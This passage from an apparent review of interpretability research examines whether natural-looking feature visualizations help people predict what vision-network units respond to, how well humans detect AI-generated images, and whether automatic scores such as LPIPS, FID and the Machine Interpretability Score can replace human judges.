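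One possible reason is that people can choose between two photographs by overall resemblance, without knowing which part of the image matters. Suppose a unit responds to dogs, and that 80 per cent of the photographs that strongly activate it show a lawn, compared with 10 per cent of those that don't. Someone who wrongly thinks the unit responds to lawns will choose correctly whenever only the first photograph has a lawn, which happens $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72$ per cent of the time. In another 26 per cent of cases both photographs have a lawn or neither does, and guessing gets half of these right, for a total of 85 per cent. In the covering task both options are the same photograph, so this strategy fails. The person would keep the lawn visible and often cover the dog.

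The covering task may also not be sensitive enough to separate good explanations from mediocre ones. The square covers 16 per cent of the image, and its two positions can overlap. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, answered every question and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants. Ignoring the unit and always choosing the version that hides less of the main object gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time. Because the researchers scored so little above this simple rule, a modest advantage for photographs could have gone unnoticed. The margins of error would allow a difference of about five points in either direction.

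Both explanations are probably partly right. But if the first were wrong, at least some of the 19-point lead would probably remain in the covering task. The task's results therefore give good reason to doubt that photographs are much better at showing people which part of an image a unit responds to.

### Synthetic images designed to look natural

Photographs differ from synthetic images in many ways besides naturalness, so a fairer test compares one synthetic image with another. Fel and colleagues did this for MACO, their method, which fixes an image's amplitudes at natural values. They used the covering task with three networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer) and randomly assigned people to see MACO's images with the transparency, MACO's images without it, the older visualizations, or nothing. They tested output units for 19 classes, including peacock, broccoli and hot dog.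 Each person answered 57 questions.

In a pilot with 42 people, those who saw no explanations were right 83 per cent of the time, because the less harmful square usually landed on the background. Fel and colleagues then made the task harder by moving that square to an object of another class or to a different part of the same object.

They report their results as differences in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. Compared with seeing no pictures, MACO raised the log-odds by 0.92 without transparency and 0.69 with it, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5 ($e^{0.92}$) and 2.0 ($e^{0.69}$). Someone who would be right 60 per cent of the time without pictures has odds of 1.5, so MACO would raise their accuracy to about 79 or 75 per cent. Both versions also did significantly better than the older visualizations, and they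 didn't differ significantly from each other.

The older visualizations were not significantly better than no visualization. This is compatible with the 2021 finding of Zimmermann and colleagues that the same kind of image raised people's scores from 60 per cent to 68. The differences that Fel and colleagues report imply that the older images raised the log-odds by about 0.26, which would take a score from 60 per cent to 66. Together, the results suggest that the older images help slightly, if at all.

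Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people but excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174 in the analysis. Some of the 17 had probably misread the question, since random guessing would put only about 5 per cent of people below that threshold. But if one kind of picture had misled people, excluding these participants would have removed some of the evidence of that.

The choice of output units is a more serious limitation. Suppose a photograph shows a hot dog beside a computer mouse, and the two squares cover one object each. Anybody who recognises a hot dog in the visualization will choose correctly, but the words "hot dog" would have helped just as much. The experiment had no group that saw only the class name, so it can't show that MACO's images gave people more information than the name. Names are less help when both squares cover parts of the same object, because the person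 has to know which part the network responds to, but the analysis pools the two kinds of question. Naming the class was much less useful in the 2021 experiment, where the units came from inside the network and the photographs that illustrated a unit rarely had the same label as the test photograph.

MACO's images make it easier to recognise the intended class, which is an improvement, but the researcher already knew the class. It remains uncertain whether MACO would help as much with a unit inside the network, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

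Görgün and colleagues did test units inside a network. They gave the covering task to 42 people, using four output units and nine randomly selected inner units of ResNet-50, and compared VITAL, their method that matches the activations of real photographs, with three others. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Output units | Inner units |
|---|---|---|
| Older visualizations | 90.5 | 87.3 |
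| MACO | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100 | not applicable |
| VITAL | 100 | 95.2 |

The output units were too easy to tell the better methods apart. Even DeepInversion, whose dogs were hard to recognise, got a perfect score.

The results for the inner units are more interesting, but they are reported more precisely than the amount of data justifies. The percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, in which case people answered 120 correctly with VITAL and 112 with MACO. If the answers were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. But they weren't fully independent, because they all came from the same people judging the same nine units.

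Görgün and colleagues do not report a control group that saw no pictures, so it is hard to say how much the older visualizations contributed to the 87.3 per cent score. People without pictures scored 60 per cent in the 2021 experiment and 83 per cent in the MACO pilot, so the visualizations may have helped a lot or hardly at all.

### Ratings and names

The gaps between methods look much wider when people rate the images instead of using them. In a separate study by Görgün and colleagues, 58 volunteers rated visualizations from 1 to 5. They judged how well each image fitted the class name for ten output units, and how well it fitted photographs that strongly activate the unit for ten inner units. In both parts, VITAL received roughly ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as its competitors.

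In the covering task, by contrast, the same method led MACO by about six points on inner units. Part of the contrast comes from the scales, since a method can't gain much over a rival that is already at 89 per cent. But people who used MACO's images did well, while someone who saw only the ratings would expect those images to be nearly useless for prediction.

The design of the ratings for inner units also favours VITAL, because raters judged how well each image resembled the kind of patches that VITAL starts from and MACO never uses. A method that returned one of the photographs would probably have scored best. The result confirms that VITAL achieves what it was optimised for, but an image can resemble a set of photographs without showing which of their many properties the unit responds to.

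Görgün and colleagues point out that ratings against a class name are open to another bias. Once people have read "espresso", they can find a cup in a picture that they would not have recognised without the hint. In the third part of the study, they therefore left the name out and asked people to say what each image showed. A language program then measured how close each answer was to the true class. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods. At the fifth percentile, its similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

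Free naming is better evidence than a rating because a name can be wrong. It still can't show much about the network, for the same reason as in the MACO study. The correct answer was the class name, so a person who typed "espresso" had recovered a label the unit already had. Nobody in the study named an inner unit and then checked the name against the network.

Zhou and colleagues did ask people to describe internal features. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder on the vision model DINOv3 and picked 100 of its features at random. For each feature, four people looked at sets of four images without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images in each set had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. Zhou and colleagues' own diffusion method, designed to stay close to natural images, averaged 2.92. MACO averaged 1.92, and DiffExplainer, which searches for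 a text prompt that makes an image generator produce strongly activating images, averaged 1.95.

In this study, unlike the others, Zhou and colleagues tuned the methods to produce images that activated the features about equally, with averages of 16.2 for their own method, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer. The difference in clarity therefore can't come from one method's images activating the features much more than another's.

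Naturalness alone may not explain why Zhou and colleagues' method scored well. DiffExplainer also uses a generator trained on natural images, but it did no better than MACO. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to DiffExplainer's text prompt, which can't convey what is hard to put into words. If they are right, their own method did well partly because it could search among more images, and training a generator on natural images isn't enough to make an explanation clear.

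Above all, Zhou and colleagues didn't check whether the descriptions were true of the features. They found that descriptions of their method's images varied least, but the raters could all have made the same mistake. If the diffusion model tended to turn curved edges into wings, all four raters might write "wings" and give the set a 4. To test the descriptions, the raters would have had to use them to predict the feature's activation on new photographs.

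### Likeness to the test images

When the explanations and the test images are both photographs, the explanations may help people because they resemble the test images rather than because they are natural. Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection that this is unfair to synthetic images. They replied that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs, so the test should include them.

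Anyone who wants to predict a unit's response to photographs should study photographs, but that doesn't show that photographs help because they are natural. People who had studied pencil drawings that strongly activate a unit might predict its response to other pencil drawings better than people who had studied photographs. If so, the useful property would be resemblance to the test images, and a researcher who wanted to predict responses to X-rays should ignore how much an explanation looks like an everyday photograph.

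The synthetic images in the first experiment also almost always activated a channel about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so they may have exaggerated whatever the channel responds to. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation as soon as an image reached the activation level of a photograph, but the resulting images were pale, showed hardly any meaningful features and looked no more natural than before. A fair comparison therefore needs a way to control activation and naturalness separately.

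A third difference is that natural examples and VITAL's images depend on photographs already selected for the unit, while MACO's images and the older visualizations don't. An explanation based on such photographs can show what activates the unit within that collection, even if the final picture looks peculiar. This extra information could account for all of VITAL's lead over MACO on inner units.

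### An experiment that would isolate naturalness

To test whether naturalness itself helps, researchers would have to vary it while holding the activation fixed, then measure how well people predict the network. Zhou and colleagues came close to varying naturalness this way, but they collected ratings instead of predictions. The covering experiments measured prediction, but their images differed in activation, in the information behind them, or in both.

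For every unit, the researchers would look for several sets of images whose activation $s(x)$ and unnaturalness $R(x)$ satisfy

$$s(x) = m, \qquad R(x) = r$$

with the same $m$ for every set and a different $r$ for each. A good choice of $m$ would be the typical activation of the unit's natural examples, since photographs are then known to reach it. The measure $R$ should cover one sense of naturalness at a time. One version of the experiment would vary the image statistics, another the apparent realism and another the recognisable content. A separate group of people would confirm that the sets really differ in the intended way. All of the sets should also draw on the same information about the unit, so either every set uses selected photographs or none does.

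Changing $r$ will often change what the images show, because very different images can activate a feature equally. The more natural set might contain whole dogs where the other contains patches of fur. If people then predict better with one set, the reason could be what its images show rather than how natural they look. It would be useful to also test altered versions of the same photographs, using changes that don't affect the unit's activation. For example, if a unit doesn't respond to colour, the researchers could invert the colours of its natural examples, which would make them look less natural while keeping the shapes and the activation the same.

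The units should come from inside the network, so that people can't succeed by naming a class. One group would see no explanation. Another would see only a short verbal description of the unit, to test whether the pictures add anything to a few words. Researchers would also need to measure the guessing level, because people can sometimes eliminate the wrong answer.

Everyone would then predict the unit's response to two kinds of test image. The first would be ordinary photographs, including some that activate the unit moderately. The second would be unusual inputs, such as drawings, photographs with altered colours, familiar objects in unfamiliar places, and images with an artificial pattern like a strengthened version of the hospital scanner's ripple. Comparing the two kinds would separate accounts of naturalness that make the same prediction for ordinary photographs:

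| Account of natural-looking explanations | Ordinary photographs | Unusual inputs |
|---|---|---|
| People read them more accurately | They help | They help |
| They resemble the test photographs | They help | They make little difference |
| They leave out patterns that the unit uses | They may still help | They make prediction worse |

Existing experiments tested people almost entirely on ordinary photographs, where natural-looking explanations could do well under any of the three accounts. The results so far are therefore consistent with both the view that explanations should look natural and the view that an accurate one will look strange. Different accounts could also be right about different units, so researchers should report results for each unit as well as on average.

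The experiment would have to be fairly large. To detect a difference between two rates of correct answers, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a probability of 80 per cent at the usual threshold for significance, each group has to give roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

answers. For 75 and 80 per cent, that is about 1,090. The true requirement is higher, because answers from the same person or about the same unit tend to be alike. This is several times what the VITAL comparison had for inner units, but with five groups and two kinds of test image it comes to around 11,000 answers, less than a tenth of what Zimmermann and colleagues collected for their comparison of nine networks.

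## How well people judge synthetic images

That experiment depends on people being able to judge naturalness, because a separate group would need to confirm that some sets of images look more natural than others. There is good evidence that people can do this for image statistics.

### Real patches and imitations

In *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics*, Gerhard, Wichmann and Bethge tested whether people could distinguish tiny patches of real greyscale photographs from imitations. They cut 64 patches from pictures of outdoor scenes, magnified them, tiled them into a square and showed it next to a square of 64 imitation patches. Both squares disappeared after three seconds, and participants said which one came from real photographs. They then heard a tone indicating whether they were right.

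The imitations came from mathematical models of natural images. One model treats a patch as a mixture of simple striped components and assumes that the amount of each component is independent of the others. The researchers measured these amounts in 64 real patches and shuffled them between patches, so a new patch might take its first component from patch 7 and its second from patch 30. If the model's assumption were right, the new patches would be as natural as the real ones. Anyone who can tell them apart must be using a regularity the model leaves out.

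People told them apart 94 per cent of the time. They were right 96 per cent of the time against a model that captures only correlations between pairs of pixels, and 84 per cent of the time against patches that kept their amplitudes but had random phases. The best model sorts patches into 16 groups and describes each group separately. People could only guess when its patches were smallest, but they still chose correctly 73.6 per cent of the time when the patches were largest. No model consistently fooled people with patches of 5 by 5 pixels or larger. In general, models that fitted natural images better produced imitations that were harder to spot.

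Only 16 people judged most of the models and 12 judged the best ones, but each person gave 30 answers for every model and patch size. They had 20 practice trials per model and hardly improved after that, so they probably had most of this knowledge before the experiment.

Some of the differences people noticed were in brightness and contrast rather than shape. In a follow-up with three people, Gerhard and colleagues scrambled the pixels of both squares. Scores against the two simplest models stayed near perfect, so the distribution of light and dark must have been enough to identify the imitations. In another follow-up, the researchers made contrast vary from patch to patch as it does in real photographs, and accuracy against the striped-component model fell to 62 per cent. People may therefore call a visualization unnatural because of its contrast, even if its shapes are typical of photographs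 and are what the unit responds to.

People also notice some irregularities more easily than others. *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* reports that people's sensitivity to small black-and-white patterns closely follows how much those patterns vary among natural images. *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* (Tesileanu, Conte and colleagues, 2020) extends this result to many grayscale patterns. Viewers will probably be slow to notice when a visualization differs from photographs in a pattern that hardly varies among photographs.

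### Sensitivity and bias

Apparent realism is harder to measure, because people usually judge one image at a time and can favour one answer. Suppose they call 70 per cent of real photographs real, but also 60 per cent of synthetic images. With equal numbers of each, they are right 55 per cent of the time. That figure depends on both how well they can tell the images apart and how readily they answer "real".

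Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every image gives the viewer some impression of artificiality, and that the viewer answers "synthetic" when the impression exceeds a cut-off. The impressions from real and synthetic images follow two bell curves of equal width. Let $H$ be the proportion of synthetic images that people call synthetic and $F$ the proportion of real photographs that they call synthetic. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Then

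$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is zero for someone who can't tell the images apart. Bias, $c$, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves, and it is positive for someone who leans towards answering "real". In the example, $H$ is 0.40 and $F$ is 0.30, so $z(H)$ is about −0.25 and $z(F)$ about −0.52. This makes $d'$ about 0.27 and $c$ about 0.39, which means these people can barely tell the images apart and lean towards "real".

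Researchers who ask people to rate the realism of visualizations should mix in real photographs and report the results for both, because the share of synthetic images that people take for photographs doesn't show how well they can tell the two apart. If people took 60 per cent of the synthetic images for photographs but called 95 per cent of the real photographs real, $d'$ would be about 1.4 and the synthetic images would be fairly easy to tell from photographs.

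### Real or generated?

Much of the earlier research used faces made by generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. Nightingale and Farid found in 2022 that people often couldn't tell such faces from real ones and rated them as more trustworthy. In 2023, Miller and colleagues reported that people judged some synthetic faces, especially White ones, to be human more often than actual human faces. They called this effect, which amounts to a negative $d'$, "AI hyperrealism". According to *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, they attributed it to synthetic faces seeming more average, more familiar and less memorable. *When fakes feel real* later confirmed the effect and found it was stronger in older adults.

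Hyperrealism is a problem for anyone who treats apparent realism as a merit in an explanation. If Miller and colleagues are right, an image can look more real than a photograph because it is more typical, so people could rate the generic images that strong priors tend to produce as highly realistic.

Studies of newer generators differ on how well people detect synthetic images. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) found that 62 per cent of about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 people in an online game were correct. According to PC Gamer, the game used 350 real images and 700 from generators including DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 3 and Midjourney 6. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) reports that 165 people who sorted photographs and Midjourney images were right 54 per cent of the time and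 improved little with repeated attempts. Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, reports that US adults identified about 71 per cent of images from early Midjourney models but 54 per cent of those from models released since 2025.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found a much higher average accuracy, 85.2 per cent. They took 70 real portraits and had ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 each write a prompt to recreate every portrait and then generate an image from it. Each of the 1,664 participants judged 20 portraits, half of them real.

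Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, whereas Kim and Kim used a recreation of every portrait in their set, so people haven't necessarily become better at the task. Kim and Kim don't claim that they have. The age of the generators can't fully explain the difference in results, because Kim and Kim used systems available in July 2025.

Accuracy can differ more between images in a single study than these averages differ from each other. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people correctly identified 76 per cent of the generated images and 74 per cent of the photographs. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 32 to 99 per cent for generated images and from 28 to 92 per cent for photographs, so at least one photograph looked fake to most people. A researcher's choice of images could therefore make people seem good or bad at telling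 the two apart.

Some studies report results for real and synthetic images separately, which is enough to estimate sensitivity ($d'$) and bias ($c$). *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) used photographs from the internet and AI-generated images. In *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images*, 53 physicians, most of them experts, judged pictures of growths in the bowel. In *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images*, 252 people judged photographs of smiles after dental treatment and versions of them enhanced by ChatGPT with DALL-E 3. The table also includes the portraits and the diffusion-model images. The values of $d'$ and $c$ are approximate because they come from averages over many people.

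| Images | Real ones called real | Synthetic ones called real | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 60% | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Internet photographs and AI images | 66.9% | 44.2% | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Smiles after dental treatment | 81.5% | 63.2% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Bowel growths, judged by physicians | 80% | 34% | 1.25 | 0.21 |
| Photographs and diffusion-model images | 74% | 24% | 1.35 | −0.03 |
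| Portraits | 85.7% | 15.3% | 2.09 | 0.02 |

People distinguished real from synthetic about equally well for the internet images and the smiles. But they took 63 per cent of the synthetic smiles for real, compared with 44 per cent of the synthetic internet images. Most of that gap comes from a greater readiness to answer "real" for smiles, rather than from the smiles being better fakes. People also rated the enhanced smiles as more attractive than the real ones, by 69.2 to 53.9 on a visual scale.

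AI models can show the opposite bias. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 models the same portraits. Claude Fable 5 identified every synthetic portrait and had a $d'$ of 3.41, compared with 2.33 for people in their twenties. But it called 22.7 per cent of the real photographs synthetic, so its accuracy was 88.6 per cent, almost the same as that of the people in their twenties. With the same sensitivity and an unbiased cut-off, it would have scored about 96 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less biased, scored 92.8 per cent.

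### Who is looking, and at what

Results depend on the raters as well as the images. In the portrait study, accuracy fell from 88.5 per cent for people in their twenties to 65.9 per cent for those in their sixties. People on computers did 3.65 percentage points better than people on phones, which may partly reflect who uses which device. The same portraits would therefore seem far more "realistic" in a study of older raters than in a study of students. If two papers report realism ratings from different groups of people, the difference may be due more to the groups than to the images.

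Raters' confidence helps only a little in predicting their accuracy. People who were more confident that they could detect AI images tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.38 when Kim and colleagues recomputed it from the published data. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites an earlier study of social media users that found a pronounced gap between how well people thought they could recognise AI-generated material and how well they actually could.

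Participants in the portrait study also ticked the cues they had used. After Kim and colleagues controlled for age, sex and device, texture was the only one of nine visual cues associated with higher accuracy, with an advantage of 3.8 points. About half of the participants said they had relied on feeling or intuition. The texture result suggests that a visualization could fail a realism test because of its surface, even if the object it depicts is exactly what the unit responds to. VITAL's painting-like images might well fail in this way, although people used them successfully to predict a unit's responses.

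### Guessing a machine's label

People can also judge what an image shows when it isn't at all realistic. The main evidence that they can do this for images that look meaningless comes from Zhou and Firestone (2019), *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. Other researchers had evolved 48 abstract patterns that the classifier AlexNet confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob it labelled a "bagel". Zhou and Firestone showed people each pattern with AlexNet's label and one taken at random from the other 47 patterns, and asked which the machine had chosen. People picked AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time.

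People still did better than chance when the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the golden blob, and when all 48 labels were on the screen. The same was true for patterns resembling television static and for photographs that a network misclassified because of a small patch of noise. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines classify images.

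Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. For most of the experiments, Zhou and Firestone had reported how many people beat chance instead of how often people agreed with the machine. When people chose from 48 labels, 88 per cent of them beat chance, but matching the machine on 2 of the 48 patterns was enough to do so. By this measure, about 45 per cent of blindfolded people would appear to agree with the machine. Average agreement was about 10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance.

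Educated guessing could roughly explain both the 74 per cent with two labels and the 10 per cent with 48. Suppose the colours and curves of a pattern let someone rule out half of the 48 labels, but never the machine's. When choosing between two labels, they will have ruled out the random alternative in 24 cases out of 47 and can guess in the rest, so they will be right about 76 per cent of the time. When choosing from all 48, they have to guess among the remaining 24 and will be right about 4 per cent of the time. A few patterns that clearly depict their label could account for much of the gap between 4 and 10 per cent, and Dujmović and colleagues found some, including one that looks like a chain-link fence.

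They then tested the guessing explanation by asking people to choose among four labels for each of ten patterns. For an orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange curve. People chose the network's label 28.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When the alternatives were random, they chose it 49.8 per cent of the time. The patterns and the network's labels were the same in both conditions, so the choice of alternatives accounts for the difference.

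The choice of images mattered just as much. For the same ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues compared the patterns that people had found most and least like the named object. People agreed with the network well above chance on the best patterns and below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. The researchers also made their own static-like images to fool two networks. People's choices matched the networks' no more often than chance overall, and no single image produced agreement significantly above chance.

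Dujmović and colleagues used their own judgment to pick the most tempting competing labels, so 28.5 per cent is no more a neutral measure of human ability than 74 per cent is. But the network chose "volcano" from a thousand options that included "lighter" and "missile", and someone who understood its choice should be able to pick "volcano" over those labels too. The harder test therefore comes closer to measuring what researchers need from an explanation. Tests of a single unit likewise need photographs that are hard to sort by general resemblance.

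Another of Zhou and Firestone's experiments weakens the idea that people were reasoning about the machine. They repeated the task with 48 labels but asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine. Average agreement with AlexNet was 9.96 per cent, compared with 10.12 per cent for people who had tried to guess its answer. People probably chose the label for whatever the pattern looked most like to them, which matches the network's answer only where the network responds to a resemblance that people can also see.

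Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher small changes spread over every pixel of a photograph. They attribute this to the limits of human eyesight rather than to a difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also make strange mistakes when someone changes an object's colour or pose, which anybody can see. This dispute matters less for explanations than for theories of vision, because a radiologist who can't see the scanner's ripple can't use it to predict the classifier's output, whatever the reason.

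Even so, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that subtle alterations designed to mislead networks also influence people's judgments. But a slight influence doesn't mean that people could describe the alterations or predict their effect on a particular unit.

### Judging explanations

In all of these experiments, people judge where an image came from or which label fits it, but never what a unit responds to. The results are therefore useful mainly for deciding how far to trust ratings of naturalness and for designing tests that people can't pass by elimination.

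People are also unlikely to mistake most feature visualizations for photographs. The repeated eyes and unnatural colours of the older ones make it obvious that a computer produced them. The mistake is more likely with methods that use modern image generators, such as the diffusion method of Zhou, Luo and colleagues. People who took one of its images for a photograph would assume that the whole scene was real, and might treat it as a natural example of what activates the unit.

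Labeling the image as synthetic would correct that mistake, however bad people are at detecting generated images, but it wouldn't show them which parts came from the generator.

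## Whether automatic scores can replace human judges

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) estimates that testing people on every unit of 835 vision networks, over 70 million units in total, would cost more than a billion dollars. The human comparison of nine networks cost at least $12,000 and covered only 767 units. Researchers therefore often use a program instead of human judges.

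These programs measure different things. A perceptual similarity metric compares two images, an image quality score estimates how good or undistorted a single image looks, and FID compares two sets of images.

### Similarity metrics

Comparing two images pixel by pixel is a poor guide to how alike they look. Blurring a photograph, for example, changes most pixels very little, although people notice the blur at once. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, instead compared the activations that two images produce in an image classifier. Their metric is called LPIPS, for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. In the notation of *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021),

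$$\text{LPIPS}(X,Y) = \sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\text{MSE}\big(\tilde X^{(i)}_j,\, \tilde Y^{(i)}_j\big)$$

Here $\tilde X^{(i)}_j$ is the normalised output of channel $j$ at stage $i$ of the classifier, and MSE is the average squared difference between the outputs for the two images. The non-negative weight $w_{ij}$ reflects how much the channel matters to people. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean less similar images.

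The weights come from 484,000 human judgments. Participants saw a small patch of a photograph and two altered versions of it, and took about three seconds to pick the version closer to the original. Some alterations were simple, such as noise, blur and compression, and others came from programs that sharpen or colour images.

Zhang and colleagues used patches only 64 pixels wide, partly to focus people on visual detail instead of meaning. They point out that a red circle could be more like a red square or more like a blue circle, depending on which sense of similarity one has in mind. LPIPS therefore models one kind of similarity, which may not be the kind a person uses to decide what nine photographs have in common.

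DreamSim is a newer metric for comparing whole images. It represents each image as a list of numbers computed by several vision networks, and compares two images by the angle between their lists. Its developers adjusted the networks to match people's choices about which of two computer-generated images is more like a third.

Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, distinguish images with similar content from distorted images of the same content. They argue that metrics like LPIPS blur this distinction, because a classifier learns to ignore many differences that don't affect the label, and nobody knows exactly which ones. These metrics can also react to changes that people can't see.

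### Image quality scores

A feature visualization has no original to compare it with, so researchers often use scores that need only one image. Two older ones, BRISQUE and NIQE, rely on statistical regularities in undistorted photographs. Both start by normalising contrast. For a pixel with brightness $I$, on a scale from 0 to 255, the program computes the average brightness $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ in a small window around the pixel, then replaces $I$ with

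$$\hat I = \frac{I - \mu}{\sigma + 1}$$

A pixel of brightness 120 in a sunlit area with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 19 gets a value of 1. So does a pixel of brightness 24 in a shadow with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 3. This step removes differences in lighting and leaves the fine texture.

In undistorted photographs, the normalised values roughly follow a bell curve, and neighbouring values are related in regular ways. Noise, blur and compression disturb these patterns. BRISQUE and NIQE both summarise the patterns in 36 numbers. BRISQUE turns these numbers into a quality score with a formula fitted to human ratings. NIQE measures how far an image's numbers are from those typical of good photographs, so it needs no ratings.

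Other scores come from programs trained on degraded photographs. QualiCLIP is a version of CLIP trained to give photographs lower scores the more they have been deliberately degraded. NRQM was trained to predict how people rated photographs that had been enlarged by software, a process that often leaves blurred or invented detail.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

To compute FID, a program feeds the synthetic and the real images through a classifier called Inception and records 2,048 activations from a late layer for each image. It then computes the averages $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ of the real and generated images' activations, and their covariances $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$, which describe how the activations vary together:

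$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\,(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single activation, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose real images have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A varied set of synthetic images with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2 has an FID of 4. A set of one image repeated many times, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0, also has an FID of 4.

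A more serious drawback of using FID to evaluate explanations is that the score usually doesn't depend on which image belongs to which unit, because FID needs many images and researchers pool visualizations of many units to get them. If a method swapped its pictures of the cat unit and the aeroplane unit, its pooled FID would stay the same, although both explanations would be wrong.

None of the human judgments behind these scores concerned an explanation of a network:

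| Score | Human judgments behind it |
|---|---|
| LPIPS | Which of two altered patches is closer to the original |
| DreamSim | Which of two generated images is more like a third |
| BRISQUE | Ratings of distorted photographs |
| NIQE, QualiCLIP | None in training; the developers checked the scores against ratings of distorted photographs |
| NRQM | Ratings of photographs enlarged by programs |
| FID | None; the developers checked that it rises as images become more distorted |

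The range of images used to fit a score can also be narrow. BRISQUE's developers fitted it to ratings of about 800 distorted pictures, all made from 29 photographs.

### Giving the human task to a program

The best evidence for automation comes from studies in which a program performs the same forced-choice task as people. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) gave a program the nine photographs that activate a unit most and two new ones. The program chose the new photograph that was closest to any of the nine according to LPIPS, a measure of image similarity. They compared its choices with those people had made in the comparison of nine networks.

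The program agreed best with people in two early layers of a ResNet50, scoring up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was worse in later layers. Early units tend to respond to colours and textures, which LPIPS captures well, while later ones often respond to objects that look very different from one photograph to the next. Klindt and colleagues sensibly limited the rest of their analysis to an early layer. But their network was trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, whereas the human data came from networks trained on ImageNet.

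Zimmermann and colleagues replaced LPIPS with DreamSim and also gave the program the photographs that activate the unit least. Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating set and $E^-$ the weakly activating one, and let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two new photographs, of which $q^+$ is the right answer. Write $s(q,E)$ for the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

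$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big\{[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)] - [s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)]\big\}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The average of $p$ over 20 such choices is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). The researchers set $\alpha$ using human results for 5 per cent of the units, and it is the only number they fitted to those results.

Suppose $\alpha = 6$ and the right photograph has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strongly activating set and 0.30 to the other set, while the wrong photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The differences are 0.30 and −0.10, which are 0.40 apart, so $p = \sigma(6 \times 0.40)$, or about 0.92.

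MIS predicts human performance very well. Its correlation with people's scores was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. The researchers estimate that noise in the human scores alone would limit the correlation for units to about 0.82, so 0.80 is close to the best possible. Each human score rests on about 30 answers, so a unit that people would get right 85 per cent of the time in the long run can easily score 79 or 91 per cent.

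The researchers also tested the score on units that people had not yet judged. From GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 such units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, then gave the task to 236 people. The high-scoring units, with an average MIS of 0.99, were easier for people than randomly chosen ones, and the low-scoring units, with averages of about 0.6, were harder. The correlation between MIS and human performance was 0.85. Testing only the extremes makes a high correlation easier to obtain, but the researchers computed the scores before collecting the human results, so they could not have tuned the score to fit them.

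The choice of similarity metric mattered only for single units. When the researchers replaced DreamSim with LPIPS, the correlation across networks stayed at 0.98, but the correlation across units fell to about 0.5. A score can therefore rank networks almost perfectly while predicting only moderately well whether people can understand a particular unit. The researchers also computed MIS for feature visualizations instead of photographs and found a correlation of 0.95 with people across networks.

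### What the program copies

Rearranging the terms inside the braces of the formula gives

$$[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)] + [s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)]$$

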